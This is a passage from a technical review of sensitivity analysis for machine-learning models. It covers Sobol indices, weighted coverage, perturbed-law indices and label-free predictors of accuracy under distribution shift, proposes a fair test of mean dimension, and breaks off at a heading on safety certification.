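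Pal and colleagues did not test whether models make more errors in thinly covered states. *One-hot news*, a study of models that predict how pairs of drugs act together on cells, suggests that simple counts may not help much to predict errors. It found that how often each drug and each cell type occurred in training explained at most about 1% of the variance in squared error. However, it counted drugs and cell types individually, so the result does not rule out an effect of missing combinations.

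### Weighting the gaps by what the model uses

Coverage also doesn't measure whether the model's output depends on a combination. If the camera system's output doesn't depend on the type of road, it doesn't matter that the training data contain no motorways at night. *TestifAI* (2026) similarly criticises combinatorial methods for deep learning, which are designed for diversity and coverage but don't predict how interactions affect the model.

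A natural remedy is to weight each missing combination by the model's variance share for it. For a set of factors $u$, let $m_u$ be the fraction of cases in use whose values for those factors never occurred together in training. The weighted measure is then

$$W=\sum_{u\ne\varnothing}\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma^2}\,m_u.$$

Suppose the three kinds of journey in use are equally common. Fog at night is new and makes up a third of the journeys, so $m_u$ is 1/3 for weather and light. Motorway driving at night is also new and makes up two thirds, so $m_u$ is 2/3 for light and road. For weather and road, $m_u$ is zero. Suppose also that three models each have half their variance in single-factor effects and half in one pairwise interaction.

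| Interaction in the model | Unweighted set difference for pairs | $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and road | 25% | 0 |
| Weather and light | 25% | 0.17 |
| Light and road | 25% | 0.33 |

The measure includes terms of every order, so we don't have to choose $t$. It also makes version (a) more precise. If a combination of two values is new, any larger combination that contains it is also new, so $m_u$ never decreases as we add factors to $u$. High-order terms therefore tend to raise $W$, but only to the extent that the new data contain combinations missing from training.

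Calculating the variance shares requires running the model on every combination of factors, including those missing from the training data. This is easy when the factors are the model's own inputs. If the model instead takes camera images, and the factors are weather and time of day, it requires a simulator or some other way to produce images of fog at night. The images don't need labels.

A more serious problem is that $W$ depends on the interactions the model has learned, which may differ from those the task requires. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on $x_1x_2$ without examples in which both inputs were $-1$, and it learned an almost purely additive function. Its $W$ is therefore close to zero, even though it gets the missing case wrong. A model that had learned $x_1x_2$ correctly would have all its variance in the interaction and, if all four combinations were equally common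 in use, a $W$ of 0.25. $W$ would therefore be higher for the correct model than for the one that fails, while unweighted coverage would at least show that a combination was missing.

None of the coverage studies discussed here calculates $W$. Pal and colleagues also propose a weighted version of blind-spot mass, but their weights represent how harmful an error would be, with falls weighted more than walking, for example. The closest evidence comes from a pilot study by Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), which varied how evenly the training data covered combinations of features. On one data set, with several classical algorithms, feature importance scores did not predict how uneven coverage would affect performance, and uneven coverage sometimes improved it. This is discouraging for a weighted measure, but feature importance scores differ from variance shares for combinations.

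*Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes a way to measure directly which gaps matter. The method leaves one combination out of the training data, trains a new model, and compares its performance on test cases with and without that combination. For a model that finds aircraft in satellite images, the image resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both the share of detections that were correct and the share of aircraft found. The season affected only the share of aircraft found, and the satellite's viewing angle affected neither. Unlike $W$, this method can reveal interactions that a model fails to learn when the data are missing, but it requires labelled examples of every combination and a new training run for each one.

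## Can the failures themselves be traced to combinations of operating conditions?

We test version (c) of the claim by decomposing a system's failure indicator over its operating conditions, rather than a model's output over its inputs.

If fog and night instead each occur on 10% of journeys, independently, the camera system that fails only in fog at night fails on 1% of journeys, and the variance of the failure indicator is $0.01\times0.99=0.0099$. The failure rate is 10% in fog and zero without it, so the effect of fog alone has a variance of $0.1^2\times0.1\times0.9=0.0009$, which is 9.1% of the total. Night alone accounts for the same share, and the interaction between fog and night accounts for the other 81.8%. If each condition has probability $p$, the shares are $p/(1+p)$ for each condition alone and $(1-p)/(1+p)$ for the interaction.

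| Probability of each condition | Failure rate | Share of each condition alone | Share of the pair | Total index of each condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 1% | 9.1% | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 25% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 81% | 47.4% | 5.3% | 52.6% |

An engineer who did this analysis with each condition at 10% would learn from the total indices of 90.9% that neither condition can be ignored, although each explains little alone. The pair's large share would also show that the failure rate depends on how often fog and night coincide, so it can change even if each still occurs 10% of the time.

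But the engineer could not tell from the indices that the failure rate would rise to 25% if each condition became 50% likely. The indices are shares of variance, so they don't give the failure rate. They also don't show which combination fails, because a system that works only in fog at night has the same indices. The pair's share also falls as the failure rate rises, so it is a poor measure of danger. To predict the 25%, the engineer needs to know which combination fails and how often it will occur.

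### Why rare failures look like interactions

A single condition can explain most of the variance in a 1% failure rate only if the system fails nearly always when the condition holds and almost never otherwise. Such a condition would be about as rare as the failures. Most conditions are more common than that, so rare failures tend to have small first-order indices and large interactions, regardless of how the system works internally.

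*Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko et al., 2012) gives an example with the additive output $16-x_1+6x_2-4x_3$, where the inputs are independent standard normal variables. The system fails when the output is below zero, which happens about 1.4% of the time. Because the output is additive, its mean dimension is 1. The failure indicator, however, has first-order indices of 0.002, 0.258 and 0.054 for the three inputs, which leaves 69% of its variance to interactions. Its total indices are 0.198, 0.940 and 0.726, so its mean dimension is about 1.86.

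The same happens in a flood model that Gauchy, Stenger and colleagues study in *An Information Geometry Approach to Robustness Analysis for the Uncertainty Quantification* (2020). The model calculates a river's yearly maximum height from four uncertain inputs. The first-order indices add up to 0.98 for the height, but only 0.37 for the event that the height exceeds its 95th percentile. The river's flow rate has a much larger total index for the height than the roughness of its bed does (0.73 against 0.27), but the two are closer for the extreme floods (0.87 and 0.74), because these require both a strong flow and a bed that slows the water.

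So a low mean dimension for a model's output does not mean that its failures have simple causes. Version (c) has to be analyzed separately, not inferred from the indices from version (a).

The indices can also be too similar to be useful. Lemaître and colleagues added 7 to the Ishigami function and counted negative values as failures, which gave 614 failures in 100,000 runs. No first-order index exceeded 0.07, while the total indices were 0.82, 0.68 and 0.93. All three inputs matter, but an engineer who wants fewer failures cannot tell from the indices which input to change, or in which direction.

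### Shifting the conditions

Lemaître and colleagues therefore proposed a different measure, now known as a perturbed-law index. It measures how much the failure probability changes when one input's distribution changes. The index is much closer to the question of distribution shift, and calculating it requires no new model runs.

One begins by choosing the change, such as a higher mean for input $x_i$. Many distributions have the new mean, and the method picks the one closest to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $f$ is the original density, the new one is

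$$f_\delta(x_i)=f(x_i)\,e^{\lambda x_i-\psi(\lambda)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the mean and $\psi(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A normal distribution simply moves sideways, while a uniform one piles up towards one end of its range. For a yes/no condition such as fog, only the probability of "yes" changes.

The existing runs then get new weights. With $N$ runs, the estimate of the new failure probability is

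$$\hat P_\delta=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{\text{run } n\text{ fails}\}\,\frac{f_\delta(x_i^{(n)})}{f(x_i^{(n)})}.$$

Suppose we simulate 10,000 journeys for the camera system and 100 of them fail, all in fog. If fog becomes twice as common, each foggy journey counts twice and each clear one counts about 0.89 times. The 100 failures then count as 200, and the estimated failure rate rises from 1% to 2%.

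If the failure probability changes from $P$ to $P_\delta$, the index is $P_\delta/P-1$ for a rise and $1-P/P_\delta$ for a fall, so doubling the probability gives $+1$ and halving it gives $-1$. *Reliability sensitivity analysis based on probability distribution perturbation* (2013), which applies the idea to carbon dioxide storage, uses the plain relative change instead, so halving gives $-0.5$.

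For the modified Ishigami function, these indices are much more informative than the Sobol indices. Raising the mean of $x_1$ sharply reduces failures, because every failure has a negative $x_1$. Moving the mean of $x_3$ close to either end of its range makes failures roughly ten times as likely, and reducing its variance makes them much rarer.

However, shifting one input at a time can hide an interaction. If either fog or night alone rises to 50%, the camera system's failure rate rises from 1% to 5%. Adding the two increases would predict a rate of 9% when both rise to 50%, but the true rate is 25%. We can find this by reweighting for both conditions together, but someone has to think of trying that combination.

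Large shifts also make the estimate less precise. When both conditions rise to 50%, each of the 100 failed journeys counts 25 times, and the estimated failure rate of 25% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Simulating about 300 journeys under the new conditions would give the same precision as reweighting the 10,000 old ones. As with Hart and Gremaud's reweighting, the new distribution can't extend beyond the support of the old one.

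### From reactor safety to machine learning

Many safety studies focus on a high quantile, such as a temperature that only 5% of simulated accidents exceed. *Sensitivity analysis using perturbed-law based indices for quantiles* (2017) extends the method to this case. Engineers also need to compare inputs fairly, and it is unclear what change in a friction coefficient is equivalent to a ten-degree change in temperature. Gauchy and colleagues solve this with the Fisher distance, which reflects how easily two distributions can be told apart from samples. For each input, they try 100 altered distributions at the same distance from the original and record the highest and lowest resulting quantiles.

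They applied this to a simulated loss of coolant in a nuclear reactor, where the output is the peak temperature of the fuel rods' cladding and seven inputs are uncertain. They used 1,000 existing runs and no new ones. They required at least ten runs above the altered quantile, so they could not measure an increase in the quantile of more than about 4%. Changing the distribution of one input raised the quantile almost to this limit, so they could not use those runs to estimate the effect of a larger change. Regulators require operators to justify the input distributions they choose.

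Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability*, carried the idea over to machine learning. In place of simulator runs they use a labelled test set, where the model's prediction and the correct answer are both known. They reweight the examples to change a feature's mean or variance, or the covariance between two features, while staying as close as possible to the original data. If example $i$ receives weight $\lambda_i$, the error rate after the shift is

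$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,\mathbf 1\{f(x_i)\neq y_i\}.$$

Changing the covariance while preserving both means is especially relevant here. For yes/no features, the mean determines each feature's distribution, so only the joint distribution changes.

We can try it on the bird classifier from earlier, which uses only the background. Suppose the background matches the bird in 950 of its 1,000 test photographs. To imitate the zoo, where the background matches only 5% of the time, we give each of the 50 mismatched photographs a weight of 19 and each of the others a weight of 1/19. The weighted accuracy is 5%, the same accuracy the classifier would have at the zoo.

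This predicts failure under shift without any photograph from the zoo. It uses only the errors and the new mix of cases, not variance shares. One still has to choose the right shift to try, but reweighting takes so little computation that with 20 features one could try all 190 covariances. The prediction also assumes that the error rate within each group stays the same. If the zoo's ducks were of unfamiliar species, a classifier that used the birds' shape could do worse than predicted.

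*Quantile-constrained Wasserstein projections for robust interpretability of numerical and machine learning models* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that moves data points instead of reweighting them, so it can go beyond the test set and produce values that nobody has observed. The user specifies new quantiles for a feature, and the method finds the distribution that matches them while moving the points as little as possible. It works for both simulators and learned models.

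In their machine-learning example, Il Idrissi and colleagues used a small neural network that predicts whether sound waves will put out a fire. It was right on about 94% of the validation data from a set of 15,390 experiments. They moved the 80th percentile of the airflow from 12 metres per second to values between 9.5 and 14.5. The further they moved it, the more predictions changed. Near 12 metres per second, even small changes could reverse a prediction, while predictions were stable at 7 to 10 and 13 to 17 metres per second.

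A stronger airflow does put out more fires, so a changed prediction is not necessarily an error. Nobody knows whether the altered fires would have gone out, so the method cannot measure accuracy. It also preserves the dependence between features, which helps keep the altered data realistic but excludes joint shift by design.

### Tests on image classifiers

In most image data, conditions such as brightness or camera angle are not inputs to the model, so researchers have to create them. Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos* for two classifiers used to inspect manufactured parts. They varied the conditions at random, recorded the probability the classifier assigned to a class, and converted it to log-odds. They then computed the Sobol indices with the polynomial chaos surrogate mentioned earlier.

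For a network that detects faults in welds, they altered one photograph 1,000 times.

| Condition or combination | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Tilt | 0.37 |
| Brightness | 0.171 |
| Rotation | 0.11 |
| Brightness and tilt | 0.162 |
| Rotation and tilt | 0.096 |
| Brightness and rotation | 0.03 |
| All three | 0.061 |

In the paper's text, 0.03 is the influence of brightness and of rotation, but in its table it is the interaction between them. About 65% of the variance comes from first-order effects, 29% from second-order interactions and 6% from third-order interactions, so the mean dimension is 1.41.

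The other classifier checks the brand emblems on cars in BMW's factories. Bahr and colleagues took 100 real photographs of an emblem under different lighting and at different angles. The interaction between brightness and rotation accounted for the largest share of the variance (0.403), followed by rotation alone (0.368) and brightness alone (0.229). This result is less certain than the one for the welds, because the polynomial's relative error was 0.23, compared with 0.057. The analysis also covers rotations through a full circle, so the shares could be quite different if emblems on the production line are never more than a few degrees off.

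These indices describe the classifier's confidence, so the study is only a step towards version (c). If the log-odds of the correct class vary between 5 and 10, the probability stays above 99% and the classifier makes no errors, however large the interaction is. As the flood example showed, the shares can change greatly when the output is instead whether a quantity crosses a threshold. Bahr and colleagues also leave open whether indices from one photograph hold for others.

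*TestifAI* measures a model's accuracy under one or two changes at a time and uses the results to predict its accuracy under three or four. For example, three kinds of change, each either absent or applied at one of five strengths, give 216 combinations. TestifAI tests the 91 with at most two changes and trains a random forest on the results to predict accuracy on the 125 with all three. Unlike a covering array, which only ensures that the tests include certain combinations, the forest estimates accuracy on untested ones.

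The method was tried on five tasks, including recognising traffic signs, detecting objects in driving scenes and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. More than 90% of the estimates were within ten percentage points of the true accuracy. That figure includes the 91 combinations used for training, but even if all the larger errors were among the other 125, about 83% of those would be within ten points. Where all three changes were strong, the estimated average accuracy was off by at most 11 points. TestifAI reduced model runs by about 60% to 80%.

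This is good evidence that the joint effects of these changes are mostly predictable from pairs. But it concerns only average accuracy over at least a thousand inputs, which can vary smoothly even if individual failures do not. In Wan and Wang's tests on questions about pictures, many failures occurred only with a particular combination of four factors.

The forest's predictions are averages of measured results, so it cannot predict an accuracy below the lowest measured with one or two changes. If three changes together are worse than any pair, the forest will overestimate accuracy, which matters for safety. *TestifAI* acknowledges that the method can fail when higher-order effects do not show up in pairs, and finds that adding a modest number of three-way tests improves the predictions.

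A simpler method is to multiply the accuracies measured under each change alone. If three changes separately give accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and they act independently, the accuracy with all three should be about 0.504. Like the exponential of a sum discussed earlier, this product has interactions but still extrapolates. The method assumes that the model is perfect without any changes. The object detector's accuracy on unaltered images was only 82.2%, so for two changes with no effect, multiplying would predict 67.6% instead of 82.2%. Dividing by the original accuracy once for each change after the first corrects this.

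*TestifAI* weights all the combinations in a region equally and does not calculate Sobol indices. Weighting each combination by how often it occurs in a particular place would make the same table a forecast for that place, much as reweighting did for the zoo.

### Explaining a drop after it happens

Other methods start with an observed loss of accuracy and divide it among the changes in distribution that may have caused it. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews several of them. Some use Shapley values, with the changes as the players and the loss of accuracy as the payoff.

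Suppose the share of the camera system's journeys in fog rises from 10% to 20% and the share at night rises from 10% to 50%, with fog and night still independent. The failure rate rises from 1% to 10%. If we change fog first, it adds 1 percentage point and night then adds 8. If we change night first, it adds 4 and fog then adds 5. Averaging over the two orders, we attribute 3 points to fog and 6 to night.

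Now suppose the observed failure rate is 13%. The other 3 points cannot come from the frequencies of fog and night, so the relation between these conditions and failure must have changed, perhaps because the fog is thicker than before. A method called DISDE makes this kind of separation by comparing the old and new data on inputs they share. It divides a loss of accuracy into a part due to changes in the inputs and a part due to concept shift.

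These methods cannot predict a failure because they need labelled data from the new conditions, but they could provide the test that version (c) lacks. Researchers would analyse a system's failures before deployment, predict which changes in conditions will do the most harm, and compare that prediction with the attribution of the losses that follow. None of the studies discussed here does this. According to Yu and colleagues, attribution is also still difficult for images and text, which have no ready-made list of meaningful features.

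### Conditions that nobody listed

All these methods start from a list of conditions, and *TestifAI* states that its method is meant for exploring a given set of changes, not for discovering new ones. Suppose the camera system fails only on foggy nights when its lens is dirty, but the list includes only fog and night. The lens is dirty on 20% of journeys, whatever the weather or time, and the overall failure rate is 0.2%. An analyst using this list would find that the system fails on 20% of foggy nights, but could not tell why it fails on those and not the others. If lenses become dirty on 80% of journeys, the failure rate quadruples while fog and night stay as common as before, which looks to the analyst like concept shift.

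Yu and colleagues report that concept shift is common in tabular data, often because the data lack a relevant variable. The finding comes from WHYSHIFT, a benchmark with 22 natural shifts in data on subjects such as taxi journeys and road accidents. Changes in the inputs were more typical of images and text.

The analyst can notice that something is missing by checking how much of the variance the recorded conditions explain. In this example, fog and night together explain only about 20% of the variance of the failure indicator. The remaining 80% must come from things the analyst did not record, which in a real system would include differences between individual scenes. A large remainder is a reason to look for further conditions, but it does not identify them.

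One could try to replace the list of operating conditions with features that the network has learned. In *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks*, Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues summarise several layers of an image network by a few hidden features each and model the dependence between these features with a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditional probabilities. They then shift one feature at a time and measure how much the probabilities of the training examples change. With suitable settings, the Bayesian network could detect most of the adversarial attacks they tried. But detecting altered inputs is different from predicting errors under natural shift, and they note that their method does not relate the hidden features to the network's decisions. The hidden features also have no names, so an engineer who found an important one would still have to work out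 what it corresponds to on the road.

The remainder is useful only if the missing condition varied during testing. If every test car had a clean lens, the camera system would never have failed. The failure indicator would be zero on every journey, so it would have no variance and its Sobol indices would be undefined.

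## How do the indices compare with other predictors of accuracy under shift?

Sobol indices are useful for predicting accuracy under shift only if they improve on accuracy under familiar conditions, as the *TableShift* results suggested, and on a few other predictors that take little compute. The survey by Yu and colleagues sorts these methods by whether they need labelled data, unlabelled data or no data from the new conditions. The indices of a model's output need no such data, so an engineer can compute them before deployment. Most of the other predictors need unlabelled examples, such as photographs from the zoo in which nobody has named the birds.

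### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to vision transformers, and tested each on familiar and on shifted data. They rescaled every accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On many data sets the models then fell close to a straight line:

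$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{old}})+b.$$

For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10 photographs, the line explained 99.5% of the variance across 1,060 models. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, put its slope at 0.842 and its intercept at $-0.216$. A model with 90% accuracy on the old photographs should therefore have about 81% on the new ones, and a model with 95% should have about 88%. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line.

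If such a line exists, accuracy under familiar conditions is enough to rank models by their accuracy under new ones. Predicting the new accuracy itself also requires the line's slope and intercept, and estimating those directly requires labelled data from the new conditions.

This predictor is hard to beat where it works. On CIFAR-10.1, it leaves only 0.5% of the variance for mean dimension or anything else to explain. It leaves much more on Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumours in tissue samples from a hospital absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one.

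### Where the line reverses

The line can also slope downwards, so that models that are more accurate on familiar data are less accurate after the shift. Teney, Lin and colleagues reported in 2023 that this happens on several real-world data sets. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues found one way to cause it in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024). They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label, and gave some of the training images wrong labels. Among networks that memorised the wrong labels, higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on shifted data. The relation was positive when there were no wrong labels, and positive but weaker when training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong labels.

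Mean dimension might identify the networks that had memorised more, since it rose with training on random labels in the experiments by Demyanenko and colleagues. But Sanyal and colleagues also prove that, under their conditions, a shift in irrelevant features causes more errors in a linear classifier the more of those features it uses. Variance by interaction order would miss this effect because a linear classifier's scores have no interactions.

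Accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can also be positively correlated over a whole test set but negatively correlated on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for examples on which the correlation reversed. For wildlife photographs from a new camera location, the correlation was 0.89 overall but $-0.77$ on a subset of up to 1,000 images, about 16% of the total. Images in this subset tended to show partly hidden animals or come from infrared cameras. For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 overall but $-0.60$ on a subset with 77% of the images.

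A search for negative correlations tends to find some by chance, so they used separate groups of models to choose the subset and to test it. The most frequently misclassified images did not show the reversal, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that on many benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher accuracy under shift because the benchmarks don't include shortcut changes that harm models relying on them. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on a shortcut, and show that a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies should then disappear. A test of Sobol indices should include shifts of this kind, because on the other benchmarks in-distribution accuracy already predicts accuracy under shift well,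 which leaves little for the indices to explain.

### Agreement between models

Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the accuracy line without labels. The agreement between two networks is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, right or wrong. The researchers measured agreement for many pairs of networks on familiar and on shifted data, rescaled it with $\Phi^{-1}$ and fitted a line. In their experiments, this line had nearly the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line whenever the accuracies also lay on a line.

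For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of $-0.205$. It predicts an accuracy of about 88.6% for the model with 95% familiar accuracy, while the line fitted with labels predicts 87.9%. A refined version, which also uses each network's own agreement with the others, had an average error of 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 5.5 on Camelyon17. On Camelyon17 the agreements do not lie on a line either, which is a sign that the user should not trust the estimate.

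The refined version needs at least three networks, but these can be checkpoints from one training run. The slopes and intercepts match only for neural networks, not for random forests or other classical models.

### Thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, predict accuracy using only one model. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 familiar test images. They find the confidence level that exactly 900 of those images exceed, say 0.7. If 78% of the new images exceed 0.7, the predicted accuracy is 78%.

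The average error was 0.8 percentage points on natural variants of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It was between 7 and 18 points when the new data contained familiar classes but with subtypes that were absent from training.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can work for every shift. The labelled old data and the unlabelled new data are compatible with many possible sets of labels for the new data, and the accuracy depends on which set is correct.

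The bird classifier that uses only the background is as confident at the zoo as before, because half the photographs there still have a water background. The method therefore predicts 95% accuracy when the true figure is 5%. Agreement would also fail if all the networks relied on the background, because they would agree as often as before. However, Garg and colleagues prove that their estimate is correct in a simple model where the classifier gives some weight to a genuine cue as well as to a shortcut, provided that the genuine cue's distribution within each class does not change. The classifier is then less confident on inputs where the two cues conflict, and the number of inputs below the threshold matches the number of errors.

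Confidence can also change without a drop in accuracy. *Perplexity*, a standard score for language models, is high when a model gives little probability to the correct text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compares checkpoints from training. Perplexity predicted accuracy well on familiar data, where its correlation with a measure of accuracy was $-0.94$, but on shifted data the most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest perplexities.

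### Distance from the training data

Another approach is to measure how far the new inputs are from the old ones. One can compare the two distributions as a whole, or compute each new input's distance to its nearest neighbours among the training examples, usually in the network's internal representation. Neither method can detect pure concept shift, such as the household's switch to a heat pump, because the inputs stay the same.

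For each of 50 models of radar images, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) calculates the share of test images that lie close to the training data. This share correlated significantly with accuracy on only one data set, where the correlation was between 0.30 and 0.36.

The same distance can also mean different losses under different shifts. Garg and colleagues measured distance by the average drop in confidence and fitted its relation to accuracy on shifts involving familiar subtypes. When they applied this fit to new subtypes, its accuracy predictions were off by 13.3 points on average, compared with 10.2 for thresholded confidence without any fitting.

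### A common benchmark, and large pretrained models

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten predictors on 29 shifted data sets, using 1,444 trained models. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy for three of them. The last, COTT, uses a distance between the model's predicted labels on the new data and the true labels of familiar data.

| Data set | What changes | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | COTT |
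|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Time and region | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| iWildCam (wildlife) | Camera location | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Demographics | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

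For Waterbirds and CheXpert, the shifted data consist only of the subgroup on which models do worst. The correlations there come from 30 networks trained in six ways, so their exact values are uncertain. But the negative correlations are large, and shortcuts seem to be the reason. When Yu and colleagues divided another data set into subgroups without a strong shortcut, the predictors worked well again. *ALSA* (2025), a newer method based on the scores a network computes before the softmax, kept its average error below ten points on every data set tested, while each competing method exceeded ten points on at least one.

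Pretraining on other data affects how well these predictors work. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from the others on iWildCam, so pooling the two groups would give bad predictions for both. In *ODP-Bench*, thresholded confidence worked better for networks pretrained without class labels, while agreement worked best for those pretrained with labels. Most predictors did worse on a vision transformer than on a smaller ResNet, but thresholded confidence did not. That transformer is small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about the largest models. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the agreement method to large pretrained models.

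### What Sobol indices offer in comparison

| Predictor | Data needed from the new conditions | Cost | What one learns | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the line | None to rank models, labels to fit the line | Testing many models | How much accuracy falls | Excellent on some shifts, reversed on others |
| Agreement | Unlabelled | Running three or more networks or checkpoints | How much, with a check on the estimate | Good where agreement lies on a line |
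| Thresholded confidence | Unlabelled | One run per example | How much | Good on corruptions, poor where shortcuts break |
| Distance | Unlabelled | One run per example, plus a comparison with old data | How far the inputs moved, and which are unusual | Mixed |
| Sobol indices of the output | None | Many runs per example | Which inputs the output depends on | No direct test on natural shift |
| Decomposing failures by operating condition | None, but labelled tests under every listed condition | Many labelled tests | Where failures occur | No test against later failures |

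The indices take little extra computation for tabular data. With ten features and 1,000 base points, the radial design requires 11,000 model runs. For the digit network, which has 784 pixels as inputs, it requires 785,000, while thresholded confidence requires 1,000 runs for 1,000 images.

The indices have a clearer advantage in showing which inputs to investigate. An accuracy estimate of 78% does not show that fog is the problem. However, a large index shows only that the output depends on an input, and confidence scores can already flag individual predictions. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that simple scores based on the network's probabilities best detected misclassified images. For images from other data sets, the best score depended on how far the new images were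 from the old ones and on the geometry of the network's internal features. They could use that geometry to choose good scores for a new network without any shifted data. Choosing a score is a different task from predicting accuracy, but the result shows that measurements of a trained model alone can carry information about its behaviour under shift.

### A fair test

The earlier experiments on interaction order did not compare models that were equally accurate on familiar data under natural shift. Tabular data are the best place to start, because tree depth limits a boosted-tree model's interaction order. One would train boosted trees with maximum depths from one to eight, and neural networks with different amounts of input dropout. One would also vary the number of trees, the learning rate and the amount of training data, so that some deep-tree models are no more accurate on familiar data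 than the shallow ones.

From these, one can keep the models whose accuracy on familiar data lies within a band of one percentage point. With 10,000 test examples and an accuracy of about 90%, the standard error is 0.3 points, so a much narrower band would select models mostly by luck.

An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2 requires about 200 models, and a correlation of 0.1 requires nearly 800. Each model should use different settings, because retraining with the same settings and a new random seed adds little independent information. In their study of reversed lines, Salaudeen and colleagues added models until one more changed the correlation by less than 1%, which took 610 models on one data set and 1,010 on another.

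The next step is to compute each model's mean dimension, its variance by interaction order and the total index of every feature. Researchers should use the log-odds as the output, because converting scores to probabilities can itself raise the mean dimension. They should sample each feature independently from its own training distribution, then repeat the calculation without the combinations of feature values that an expert considers impossible. They should publish these numbers and the analysis they plan to run before anyone evaluates a model on shifted data.

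The three kinds of shift then need separate test sets:

- For joint shift, reweight labelled test rows so that the correlation between two features reverses while every feature keeps its own distribution. A harder version leaves one combination out of the training data and tests on it.
- For changes in single features, reweight the rows so that one feature is mostly high or mostly low. The harder version trains without the feature's highest values.
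- For concept shift, match old and new rows on their inputs, so that only the relation to the correct answer differs. Households before and after installing a heat pump would do.

Natural shifts come last, since they mix all three. At least some should be shifts like Camelyon17, where familiar accuracy predicts little.

For each kind of shift, one can fit

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}})=\beta_0+\beta_1\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{old}})+\beta_2\Phi^{-1}(C)+\beta_3\,\nu,$$

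where $C$ is the accuracy predicted by thresholded confidence and $\nu$ is the mean dimension. The fit should use some of the models and the evaluation others, including a family of models that played no part in the fit. What matters is whether adding $\nu$ reduces the prediction error on those other models. It is worth repeating the fit without $C$, because thresholded confidence needs data from the new conditions and $\nu$ does not. The share of variance at order three and above can replace $\nu$ in another run. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) compares models by F1 score, which accounts for rare classes better than accuracy does, and the same regression works with that.

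Testing version (b), that the indices show which inputs will cause a failure, requires a comparison within each model. This means shifting one feature at a time and checking whether features with higher total indices cause larger losses. The control repeats the check with the indices of a different model trained on the same data. If those indices predict the first model's losses equally well, the indices show which features matter for the task but not where the first model is weak.

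A second stage could use the networks that Yu and colleagues released with *ODP-Bench*, which include 90 for Camelyon17. Fel and colleagues' masking method takes 3,936 runs per image for each network, so testing 200 images on all 90 networks would take about 71 million runs.

### Which results would count

Version (a) would gain strong support if $\beta_3$ were negative under joint shift on most tasks and adding $\nu$ cut the prediction error on unseen models by, say, a tenth or more. The effect should be much weaker under concept shift, which leaves the indices unchanged. If $\nu$ predicted losses equally well under all three kinds of shift, it would probably be measuring a general difference in model quality, such as overfitting, that the familiar test did not detect.

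An estimate of $\beta_3$ close to zero with a narrow confidence interval would count against the claim, as would an effect that disappeared once the regression included confidence. In the second case, the indices could still be useful before any new data arrive. The result would be inconclusive if the interval were wide or if all the models had nearly the same mean dimension.

The sign of $\beta_3$ could also depend on the task. One can check this by measuring, for each task, how much familiar accuracy improves with tree depth when nothing else limits the models. If the amended claim is right and the danger is a mismatch between model and task, a high mean dimension should do harm where extra depth brings no improvement, and little or no harm where it brings a lot. If $\beta_3$ varied across tasks without following this pattern, that would count against both versions of the claim.

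## How do engineers use sensitivity analysis to certify safety-critical systems?

In safety work, engineers use sensitivity analysis mainly to decide which inputs to measure more precisely, which experiments to run, and where to leave a wider margin. Some fields require the analysis and others only recommend it, but the rules seldom specify a method.

### Pessimistic reactor calculations

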